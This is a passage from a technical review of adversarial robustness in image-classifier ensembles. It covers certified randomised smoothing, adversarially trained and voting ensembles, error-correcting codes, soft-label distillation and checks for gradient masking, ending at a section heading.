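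The noise added at prediction time should do little to stop the attack. If the ensemble's margin has gradient $g$ and changes roughly linearly, noise with standard deviation 0.03 typically shifts the margin by $0.03\|g\|_2$. An attack that moves every input value by 0.03 in the best direction shifts it by $0.03\|g\|_1$. If the gradient's 3,072 entries follow a bell curve, the attack's shift is about 44 times the noise's. A few noise draws per attack step may therefore be enough, unless the gradient itself changes sharply with the noise. The attacker can check by increasing $n$ until accuracy stops falling.

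The geometric median needs more care. It depends only on the directions from the median to the students' predictions, because the unit vectors in those directions sum to zero. If a student's prediction moves straight towards or away from the median without reaching it, the median stays where it is. With two classes, predictions can move only along a line, so the gradient comes only from the middle student, even when another would be easier to fool. CrossMax had a similar problem.

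One way around this is to compute the median by repeated weighted averaging, with a constant $\mu$ that softens the distances:

$$q\leftarrow\frac{\sum_m w_mp_m}{\sum_m w_m},\qquad w_m=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\|q-p_m\|_2^2+\mu^2}} .$$

With a large $\mu$, the weights are nearly equal, so the result is close to a plain average and every student's gradient contributes. As $\mu$ shrinks, the result approaches the true median. An attack can start with a large $\mu$, reduce it gradually, and test each image on the real rule.

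The attacker should then run the finished image through CEAR many times with fresh noise and record how often it is wrong.

Square Attack provides the missing gradient-free check, but random outputs can disrupt it, as happened with Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles. The attacker can prevent this by fixing the noise draws during the search, so that an image always gets the same score, and then retesting with fresh noise. Sadig and colleagues report that the weighted ensemble took 162 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor. At that speed, 5,000 queries with one fixed draw would take about 80 seconds per image, or less than a day for 1,000 images.

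### A guarantee that does not depend on the attack

CEAR's certificate uses randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\Pr\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

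Suppose $f$ gives the top class to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and any other class to at most a share $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every change with an l2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice $p_B$ is set to $1-p_A$, which gives $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, to certify a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, the base classifier must give the same class to at least 97.7% of the noisy copies.

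The proof asks how much damage a change $\delta$ could do to the vote among the noisy copies. The noise around $x$ and the noise around $x+\delta$ overlap, so a class that is very common around one point can't suddenly become rare around the other. The worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its share for the top class falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

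This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may even be random, so $f$ can be an ensemble with any combination rule. Masked gradients cannot affect the result because the calculation uses no gradients. Sadig and colleagues first draw noisy copies of the input to find the most common predicted class, then draw more to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's share. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise, it abstains.

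Certified accuracy at radius $R$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $R$. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius | One smoothed network | SWEEN | CEAR, weighted average | CEAR, geometric median, no varied noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 76% | 77% | 76% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 49% | 51% |
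| 0.25 | 0.75 | 22% | 30% | 36% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 42% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 6% | 9% | 15% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 1.75 | 3% | 6% | 10% | 8% |

At a radius of 0.5, CEAR's weighted average certifies 49% of images, compared with 37% for one smoothed network. SWEEN reaches 46%, so most of the gain probably comes from using several networks. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. With $\sigma=1$, the classifier gets at most 47% of images right even without an attack.

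The paper has no version of CEAR with hard labels, so it doesn't isolate what the soft labels contribute. The nearest comparison is between SWEEN and CEAR's weighted average without varied training noise. On CIFAR-10, CEAR leads by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points across the noise levels and radii with non-zero results. The two also weight their members differently, but such a small lead gives little reason to credit the soft labels. Varied training noise helped more. With $\sigma=1$, it raised the weighted average's certified accuracy from 15% to 20% at a radius of 1.0 and from 8% to 15% at 1.5.

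Some table entries look wrong. With $\sigma=0.5$, CEAR's weighted average is reported to certify 5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0. That radius is four times the noise level, so $p_A$ must be at least 0.99997. All other CIFAR-10 and MNIST entries at four times the noise level are zero, presumably because the test drew too few noisy copies to establish such a high share. On TinyImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows from 0.4 to 0.5, which is impossible if both figures come from the same set of certificates. Sadig and colleagues do not state how many noisy copies or what confidence level they used, so readers can't check these entries.

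### Which classifier has the guarantee

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, with noise of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 on CIFAR-10. A tiny change to an image could still change the answer of the base classifier $f$. The statement of CEAR's certificate describes the ensemble itself as robust, but the formula beneath it applies to the smoothed version.

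For ordinary predictions, CEAR adds noise of only 0.03 and combines the students' outputs, without a vote over many noisy copies. The attacked model also appears to differ from the certified ones. Its clean accuracy was 81.0% with the weighted average, while the certified versions of that rule got 76%, 68% and 47% at radius 0, depending on the noise. The 46% attack success and the 49% certified accuracy therefore come from different classifiers.

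Certifying a vote that uses noise of 0.03 would give only a tiny guarantee. Liang and Samavi certified their CIFAR-10 ensemble this way, using 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.9997 and the radius is about 0.10. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, that radius allows a change of less than half a step per value on the 255-step pixel scale.

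CEAR's published certificates apply only if a user deploys the smoothed classifier with the same large noise, which lowers its accuracy. An attacker could then target that classifier under an l2 limit, using the loss above with the larger noise. Successes inside a certified radius should be very rare, and repeated ones would suggest a mistake in the certification. Outside that radius, the attack would show how much of the remaining accuracy survives.

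### From l2 length to pixel limits

CEAR's certified radii and its strongest attack use different measures of distance. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03, the l2 length of the change is

$$0.03\sqrt{3072}\approx1.66 .$$

A certificate with a radius of 1.66 covers every l-infinity change of up to 0.03. CEAR's best certified accuracy is 15% at a radius of 1.5 and 10% at 1.75, so at 1.66 it lies between 10% and 15%. The standard limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, where the certified accuracy is about 10%.

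An l2 radius of 0.5 covers any l-infinity change of up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255. Against l-infinity attacks, the 49% accuracy is therefore guaranteed only for pixel changes up to a little over a quarter of the standard 8/255.

The conversion is conservative because the certificate must hold for every change with an l2 length of up to 1.66, and changes within the l-infinity limit are only a small part of these. The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy at 0.03 may therefore be higher than 10 to 15%. That figure is a lower bound, and a direct attack on the classifier would give an upper bound.

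### Other ensembles with certificates

Ensembles can improve a smoothing certificate without soft labels or hidden gradients. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, averaged the logits of networks that had the same design and training method but different random starting points. They explain the benefit through variance. When noise hits an image, each network's margin moves up and down, and averaging $k$ networks reduces the variance of that movement to a share

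$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

of its original value, where $\zeta$ is the correlation between the networks. With five networks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60%.

For example, suppose a single network's margin follows a bell curve whose mean is 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The network is then right on 93.3% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.375 at $\sigma=0.25$. Averaging five such networks moves the mean to 1.94 standard deviations above zero, so the ensemble is right on 97.4% of copies and the radius grows to 0.48.

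Horváth and colleagues used ensembles of 3 to 10 networks to raise the average certified radius by 5 to 21% over the best member. Their best average radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.86, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sadig and colleagues do not report an average radius, but their certified accuracies imply that it was at most about 0.65 for CEAR with weighted averaging at any noise level. Better training of the individual networks may explain some of the difference. Sadig and colleagues claim that CEAR outperforms existing methods, but they compared it with SWEEN and a single smoothed network, not with Horváth and colleagues' stronger ensemble. Horváth and colleagues add that SWEEN's original method does not retain strong certificates for individual images.

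*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2022), however, finds that standard ensembles improve certified robustness only marginally over a single model. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) instead combines members that already have their own certificates.

An ensemble of certified members can still be vulnerable if its combined decision isn't certified. In a cascade, an image goes from one member to the next until a member's answer can be certified. A small change to the image can make a different member answer, and that member may choose another class. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) describes an attack that exploits this. The attack found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the images that a cascade classified correctly and labelled as robust. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy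 under attack was only 11%. CEAR avoids this error by adding the noise first, letting the whole ensemble decide, and then certifying the most common combined decision.

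## Ensembles with adversarially trained members

Ensembles with adversarially trained members keep around half their accuracy when an attack at about the standard limit of 8/255 targets the combined output. They lack the guarantee of a certificate like CEAR's, which holds against every attack but covers only a small share of images at that limit. These ensembles are the best evidence that combining classifiers can add robustness. The gain over one good network is usually two to eight percentage points.

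### Why adversarial training does not need hidden gradients

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image within the attacker's reach:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the change to the image. A few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum.

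Adversarial training works only if the gradient leads to adversarial examples, because the network learns from them. A network could still lower its training loss by making its gradient less useful to the attack. This can happen with single-step attacks but is much rarer when the attack takes several steps from a random start. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still has 44.04% robust accuracy against AutoAttack on RobustBench, which lists no later attack that lowered the figure.

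Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

### Two networks trained as one

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, applied adversarial training to an ensemble that averages probabilities. Let $\bar p(x)$ be the average prediction and $\tilde x$ an image altered by seven attack steps against that average. Training minimises

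$$L\big(\bar p(x),y\big)+\rho\,L\big(\bar p(\tilde x),y\big),$$

with $\rho=1$, so clean and altered images count equally. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255.

| Model | Relative size | Clean | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, ordinary training | 2 | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 1 | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 2 | 85% | 47% | 47% |
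| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 2 | not reported | not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one | 2 | 87% | 52% | 52% |

The jointly trained pair beats a single network by eight points and a wider network of about the same size as the pair by five. Two separately trained networks do no better than the wider one, so most of the gain comes from training the members together. Lengthening the attack from 20 steps to 500 destroyed the ordinary pair's accuracy but left the jointly trained pair's unchanged, which shows that the ordinary pair only appeared robust under the shorter attack.

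The softmax inside each member can mask gradients, so Grefenstette and colleagues tested a jointly trained ensemble of four more thoroughly. They attacked the mean of the members' margin losses, which bypasses the softmax, and doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. Accuracy ended at 49.7%, compared with about 52% under 20-step PGD. They did not report the same attack on the pair, so its 52% may also be a little high. When they averaged the four members' logits instead, accuracy was 48.7%. They treat that figure as a guide to the original ensemble's true robustness, but averaging logits produces a different classifier.

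The best of the four members kept 43.9% accuracy by itself and the worst only 23.7%, so the ensemble was about six points more accurate than its best member. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that members are more confident on images where they resist the attack, which would give them more influence there, but did not test this. Going from two members to four doubled the computation but left accuracy under 20-step PGD almost unchanged.

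### A vote among ready-made networks

Training an ensemble jointly takes a lot of compute, and many adversarially trained networks are already available, so Devvrit and colleagues combined three of these at a time. Summing the networks' logits had failed because one weak member outweighed two good ones, so they switched to a majority vote, which counts every member equally.

A vote has no usable gradient, so attacks usually target the summed logits instead. Other attacks target the vote itself. The most effective of these is greedy. At each step, it finds the members that still classify the image correctly and takes a step against only the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability. It stops when the majority is wrong. Another attack takes each possible pair of members and raises the sum of their margin losses, since two wrong votes out of three are enough.

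Measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack. One voting ensemble combined a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, a TRADES network and a MART network, whose training gives more weight to misclassified images. AutoAttack on the summed logits left 65.2% accuracy, while the greedy attack built around AutoAttack's steps left 57.3%. The attack on pairs left 60.6%, but it used plain PGD steps, so its weaker result than the greedy attack's does not show that targeting pairs is a worse strategy.

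| Members of the vote | Best member | Vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 54.1% | 54.9% | 0.8 |
| Mądry's recipe, TRADES, MART | 54.9% | 57.3% | 2.5 |
| Best trio without TRADES-AWP | 54.7% | 59.2% | 4.6 |
| Best trio overall | 57.6% | 59.8% | 2.2 |

TRADES-AWP, a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training, was by far the strongest single network of the seven available. Voting helps less when the other members are much weaker than the best one. It also helps little when all three members are trained with the same defence. Devvrit and colleagues found that attacks on two TRADES networks were more similar (average cosine 0.49) than attacks on a TRADES network and one trained by Mądry and colleagues' recipe (0.2).

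These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Devvrit and colleagues report results under the single most damaging attack for each ensemble, rather than counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. They used only the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, after finding that the other two broke just one more image out of 1,000. They also chose the best of 35 trios based on results under attack. A better attack on the vote could erase a gain of 2.2 points, but is less likely to erase one of 4.6 points.

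The same caution applies to their preference for voting. With a set of five similarly robust defences, the best voting ensemble scored 59.2%, and the best ensemble they tested that summed logits scored 57.9%. AutoAttack uses the exact gradient of the sum but only a greedy approximation for the vote, so part of that difference may come from a weaker attack on the vote.

The perturbation limit was 0.03, slightly below 8/255. RobustBench lists a TRADES-AWP network at 56.2% for the full 8/255, compared with 57.6% in this test, so the trio's 59.8% would probably fall by a similar amount. The ensemble needs no new training if its members already exist, but every prediction requires running three networks.

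### Error-correcting output codes

An ensemble can also give its members different questions to answer. With error-correcting output codes, each class has its own string of bits, called a codeword, and each member learns one bit. One member might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates a different group. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword best matches the members' answers. If any two codewords differ in at least $\theta$ places, it tolerates

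$$\left\lfloor\frac{\theta-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

wrong members. With 16 members and $\theta=8$, an attacker has to fool at least four.

Verma and Swami proposed this as a defence in 2019 and reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to below 5% by attacking the members' outputs directly, which bypassed a chain of tanh, logarithm and softmax operations that had masked the gradient.

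Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, suspected a further weakness in the original design. Groups of four members shared most of their layers, so one change to an input might fool all four. They rebuilt the defence with separate networks and a simpler decoder, then attacked it with and without the operations that can mask gradients. With 16 members and no adversarial training, accuracy under the strongest l-infinity attack was 1.4% when four members shared layers, 7.1% when two did and 26.4% when none did. Accuracy fell to almost zero for both a single ordinary network and an ordinary ensemble of 16.

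The 26.4% accuracy under PGD may still overstate the ensemble's robustness. Philippon and Gagné measured 41.1% when they tested only the attack's final image, and 26.4% when they kept the last image that had fooled the ensemble during the attack. So on about 15% of the test images, PGD found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, which suggests that the gradient is unreliable. Philippon and Gagné argue that gradient masking plays little part because accuracy reaches zero at a perturbation limit of 0.08, but that shows only that the attack works at more than twice the limit used for the 26.4% result.

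Adversarial training raised accuracy further. When each member trained on images altered to fool it specifically, the ensemble kept 41.6% accuracy with two attack steps in training and 44.2% with five. When all members trained on images altered to fool the whole ensemble, it kept only 34 to 36%. Grefenstette and colleagues had found that training against attacks on the whole ensemble worked better. The number of members an attacker needs to fool may explain the difference. A successful attack on 16 binary classifiers may involve only four of them, so the other 12 train on changes not directed at them, whereas fooling an average of two networks usually requires shifting the outputs of both.

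Philippon and Gagné did not adversarially train a single ten-class network of the same design, so it is unknown how much the code itself contributes. The members cannot serve as a baseline because each is a binary classifier. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps about the same accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack, though it is much larger than any of the 16 members. The better training method also requires a separate attack on every member for every training image.

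### What soft labels add

In defensive distillation, the teacher was an ordinary network with no robustness to pass on. Robust distillation starts from an adversarially trained teacher. In a method called RSLAD, the student learns to match the teacher's soft label $t(x)$ for the clean image on both the clean image and its altered version $\tilde x$:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

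Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RSLAD with their own variant, ABSLD, in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*. Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on some classes than on others, so ABSLD gives each class its own temperature. After each pass through the training data, it lowers the temperature for classes on which the student has an above-average loss, which sharpens their labels and makes the student learn those classes harder. The figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

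| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.3% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| RSLAD | 54.0% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 54.5% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

Under AutoAttack, RSLAD gains 4.8 points over standard adversarial training and 3.1 over TRADES. This is real progress for a small network, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of soft labels, because the student also learned from a larger teacher trained with TRADES. RobustBench lists a network with the teacher's architecture and training at 53.1%, and the student recovers most of the robustness its teacher gained from adversarial training. Training the same student on smoothed labels that are equally soft but carry no information from a teacher would separate the effect of softness from that of the teacher.

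The comparison between ABSLD and RSLAD comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels, since ABSLD uses the same loss and mainly changes the temperatures. With ABSLD, robustness rises by 5.5 points for the worst class but falls by one point on average. On CIFAR-100, it rises by 1.9 points for the worst tenth of the classes and falls by 1.1 points on average. Class-wise soft labels therefore shift robustness towards the weak classes without increasing it overall. Under PGD alone, however, ABSLD scores half a point higher than RSLAD.

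Zhao and colleagues also tested label smoothing without a teacher, comparing a weight of 0.2 for every class with weights of 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. This isolates the effect of varying the smoothing across classes. With the varied weights, average accuracy under PGD rose only from 52.1% to 52.4%, but accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Standard adversarial training with hard labels scored 49.3% under PGD in their main comparison, so moderate smoothing itself may add almost three points. However, they give no AutoAttack result for the smoothed networks, and smoothing has inflated PGD scores before.

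Self-distillation uses no separate teacher. In self-adaptive training, the soft label is a running average of the network's own predictions. On RobustBench, this method reaches 53.34% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for TRADES with the same architecture and perturbation limit. Devvrit and colleagues measured a slightly larger difference, 54.65% against 54.08%. Low-temperature distillation (LTD) reaches 56.94%, 0.8 points above the TRADES-AWP network of the same design. These comparisons are between complete training recipes, so the small gains may not come from the soft labels.

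Very soft labels seem to do worse. Feature scattering uses heavily smoothed labels, which helped it score about 70% under PGD, but it scores 36.64% on RobustBench, below the network of Mądry and colleagues.

There is little evidence about soft labels in adversarially trained ensembles. The best voting ensemble without TRADES-AWP included a network trained on self-adaptive labels. But when that soft-label network replaced the member trained by Mądry and colleagues' recipe in Devvrit and colleagues' best trio, accuracy fell from 59.84% to 59.78%.

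### A mixture of nine experts

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) report a much larger gain in *Divided We Fall* with a mixture of experts, an ensemble in which a small extra network, the gate, sets each member's weight $w_m(x)$ for each image $x$. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean images, four on images from single-step attacks and four on images from PGD, then trained all nine together with the gate. The ensemble's output is the weighted sum of the members' logits, $\sum_m w_m(x)z_m(x)$.

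They report 91.2% clean accuracy and 64.2% under PGD with 100 steps and three restarts at 8/255. The attack targets the whole ensemble by following gradients through both the members and the gate. Since the model uses no randomness at test time and its accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, they conclude that it does not mask its gradients.

Their own control results undermine this. Under the same attack, ordinary networks with no defence still classified between 37% and 46% of the test images correctly. An undefended ResNet-18 should classify almost none correctly at this limit. Zhao and colleagues measured 0% accuracy for one under PGD, and RobustBench lists 0.0% for an ordinary network under AutoAttack. An attack that fails on undefended networks cannot measure how robust a defence is, even if it targets every part of that defence.

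A mistake in scaling may be the cause. Meymani and Razavi-Far normalise pixel values by dividing them by a standard deviation of about 0.2, and they clip altered images to the range from 0 to 1. If the attack altered the normalised values, a limit of 8/255 would allow only about a fifth of the intended change. The clipping would also damage the images, even if the gradient was useless. That would fit the undefended ResNet-18's results under a single-step attack, where accuracy dropped from 92% to 52% at a limit of 0.01 but only to 48% at 0.02.

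The paper's "adaptive" attack adds little because it is 100-step PGD with a single sample for expectation over transformation. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack. Even by the paper's own figures, the mixture leads a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 by only six points, 64.2% to 58.1%, and it needs nine networks and about 240 GPU-hours of training. The 64.2% is little evidence of how the mixture would do under an effective attack.

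### One accurate member and one robust member

An ensemble can also use its second member to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine an ordinary classifier with probabilities $g(x)$ and a robust one with probabilities $h(x)$:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1.$$

They set the ordinary classifier's temperature to zero, so it gives probability 1 to its chosen class. Suppose an attack has made it choose the wrong class $j$. The mixture still prefers the correct class $y$ to $j$ if

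$$h_y(x)-h_j(x)>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, the robust member's lead for the correct class must exceed 0.67. With $\alpha=0.5$, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the robust member needs more than half the weight.

Bai and colleagues found that many robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and MixedNUTS relies on this pattern. When the robust member is wrong on a clean image, its confidence is usually low, so the accurate member determines the ensemble's prediction. Under attack, the robust member is often right and confident enough to determine the prediction instead. MixedNUTS strengthens this pattern by transforming the robust member's logits with a nonlinear function that has three adjustable numbers, without retraining either network.

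Soft labels could interfere with such a mixture because they change the members' confidence. If a robust member's predictions matched labels smoothed at 0.9, it would favour the correct class by only 0.10 and would need $\alpha$ above 0.91, unless its logits were rescaled first.

The zero temperature removes the ordinary member's gradient, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to work around this. On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under the adapted attack, compared with 70.08% under the standard one. Two single networks on RobustBench that were trained on the same amount of synthetic data have about 93.3% clean accuracy and about 71% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy is 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy is 0.87 points lower. The mixture is thus more accurate than the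 single networks on ordinary images but slightly less robust.

### Where the benchmark stands

When Devvrit and colleagues reported 59.8%, the best public CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data scored 56.2%. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench now has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a single, very large network, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. The CIFAR-100 leader has 42.66% robust accuracy. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 ranking, none published after 2024.

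Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust. MeanSparse adds to the leading network an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features, and it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that computes gradients using a smoother substitute for this operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's, so RobustBench ranks it second. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered another MeanSparse model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

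Two ensembles are in the CIFAR-10 top ten. MixedNUTS is sixth, and an earlier method, adaptive smoothing, is eighth with 68.06%. Both pair an accurate network with a robust one.

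## How to check for gradient masking in a soft-label ensemble

A soft-label ensemble can mask its gradient through its members' training, its combination rule or any noise it adds. Each check detects only some kinds of masking, so a tester needs several. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating any checklist as proof, because a useless defence could pass every item on theirs and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all.

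### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues give a longer list. Most of the checks are based on the idea that an attacker with more freedom, time or information should never do worse.

| What the tester does | Result that suggests masking | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the limit until any change is allowed | Accuracy stays above chance | An attack can work at a huge limit and still fail at 8/255 |
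| Adds steps and random starts | Accuracy keeps falling, or rises | A stuck attack also stops improving |
| Compares one large step with many small ones | The single step fools more images | A masked network can resist both |
| Transfers images from another model | They succeed where the direct attack failed | Weak transfer proves little |
| Runs a gradient-free attack | It succeeds where the direct attack failed | Random noise can defeat this attack too |
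| Tries random changes | They succeed where the direct attack failed | They rarely succeed on any network |
| Plots the loss around an image | Spikes, jumps or a flat area | The plot covers two directions out of 3,072 |
| Measures the gradient | Zeros or extremely small values | A large gradient can point the wrong way |

In the large-limit check with ten equally common classes, an attack that can change each pixel by 128/255 should reduce a deterministic classifier's accuracy to 10% or less. A change of that size can turn every image the same grey, so the classifier gives them all the same class. If accuracy stays above 10%, the attack has failed, because turning every image grey would have worked better. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy for their error-correcting ensemble at a limit of 0.5, and Tramèr and colleagues recognised this as a sign of masking.

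Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack improves. This test can miss gradient masking, because an attack may stop improving when it is stuck, as PGD was on the GAL ensemble.

Attacks should be compared image by image, because average success rates can hide images that only the weaker attack gets wrong. Suppose a direct attack fools the ensemble on 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack fools it on 40. These totals look normal, since the direct attack should be stronger. But if 15 of those 40 images survived the direct attack, the two attacks together fool the ensemble on 75 images. Its robust accuracy is then at most 25%, not the 40% measured with the direct attack alone.

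For transferred attacks, Carlini and colleagues advise using a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, and images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Accuracy under these attacks can reveal masking only when compared with accuracy under white-box attacks. For example, *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes a defence that pools soft predictions from several altered copies of an image, after dropping the copy that agrees least with the others. The attacker prepares PGD images in advance on a surrogate model. Either a robust model or a masked one could classify those images accurately.

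Random changes to an image are informative only when they fool the ensemble. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points per image. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Testers usually plot the loss as the image moves along the sign of the loss gradient and along a random direction. The loss looks flat along the random direction even for an undefended network, because a random change of 8/255 per pixel value typically moves the margin only about a fortieth as far as the best change of that size. A more useful second direction is towards an adversarial example transferred from another model. If the loss rises higher in that direction than along the gradient, the gradient is misleading.

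If the plot is spiky, attacking with a smoothed gradient may help. Tramèr and colleagues did this against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so that small changes to the image make the output jump. They estimated the smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the image and ran 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

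Passing these checks gives only weak reassurance about a soft-label defence. Naseer and colleagues report that feature scattering and a similar defence with heavily smoothed labels generally pass Athalye and colleagues' tests, yet both lost much of their accuracy under an attack guided by a surrogate network. Testers should therefore run such an attack as well.

### When rounding produces the zero gradient

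A gradient can vanish even in an undefended network. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They attacked each network with Auto-PGD, using either cross-entropy or the difference between the two logits as the loss. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack for a ResNet-20 trained on two sets of images.

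| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so 100% accuracy can only mean that the attack failed. In the third row, accuracy rises as the limit grows, which is also a clear sign of masking. But the first two rows match at both 4/255 and 8/255. The network trained on clear bubbles really was hard to fool with small changes, even though its gradient was useless, so masking makes a score unreliable without proving that the network is weak.

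Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to rounding, which also hides the gradients of distilled networks. On one image the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$. Standard 32-bit numbers keep full precision only down to about $10^{-38}$. The software rounded this probability to zero, and the gradient vanished. On a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about $10^{-16}$ and the gradient stayed nonzero.

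Checking for gradients that are exactly zero is not enough, because rounding can also make a nonzero gradient wrong. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so once the correct class's logit exceeds the wrong class's by more than about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The factor $p_y-1$ in the cross-entropy gradient is then zero, while the wrong class's tiny factor remains. The resulting gradient still points toward raising the wrong logit but no longer toward lowering the correct one.

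Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, treat both kinds of error. They divide the logits by the gap $\Delta$ between the two largest, held constant when computing the gradient, and multiply them by a number $t$. The rounding error matters least when the useful part of the gradient is largest. With two classes, the size of that part is proportional to

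$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{t}},$$

which peaks at $t\approx1.28$. For the ballot image with the zero gradient, this means dividing the logits by about 76, so that the correct class has a probability of 0.78 instead of 1.

When an ensemble averages probabilities, the attacker has to rescale each member's logits before the averaging, because rescaling the ensemble's output can't recover the gradient of a member whose probabilities have already rounded to 0 and 1. Among soft-label methods, label smoothing can reduce this problem by shrinking the gaps between logits, while distillation at a high temperature can worsen it by widening them.

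### A theorem that treats zero gradients as protection

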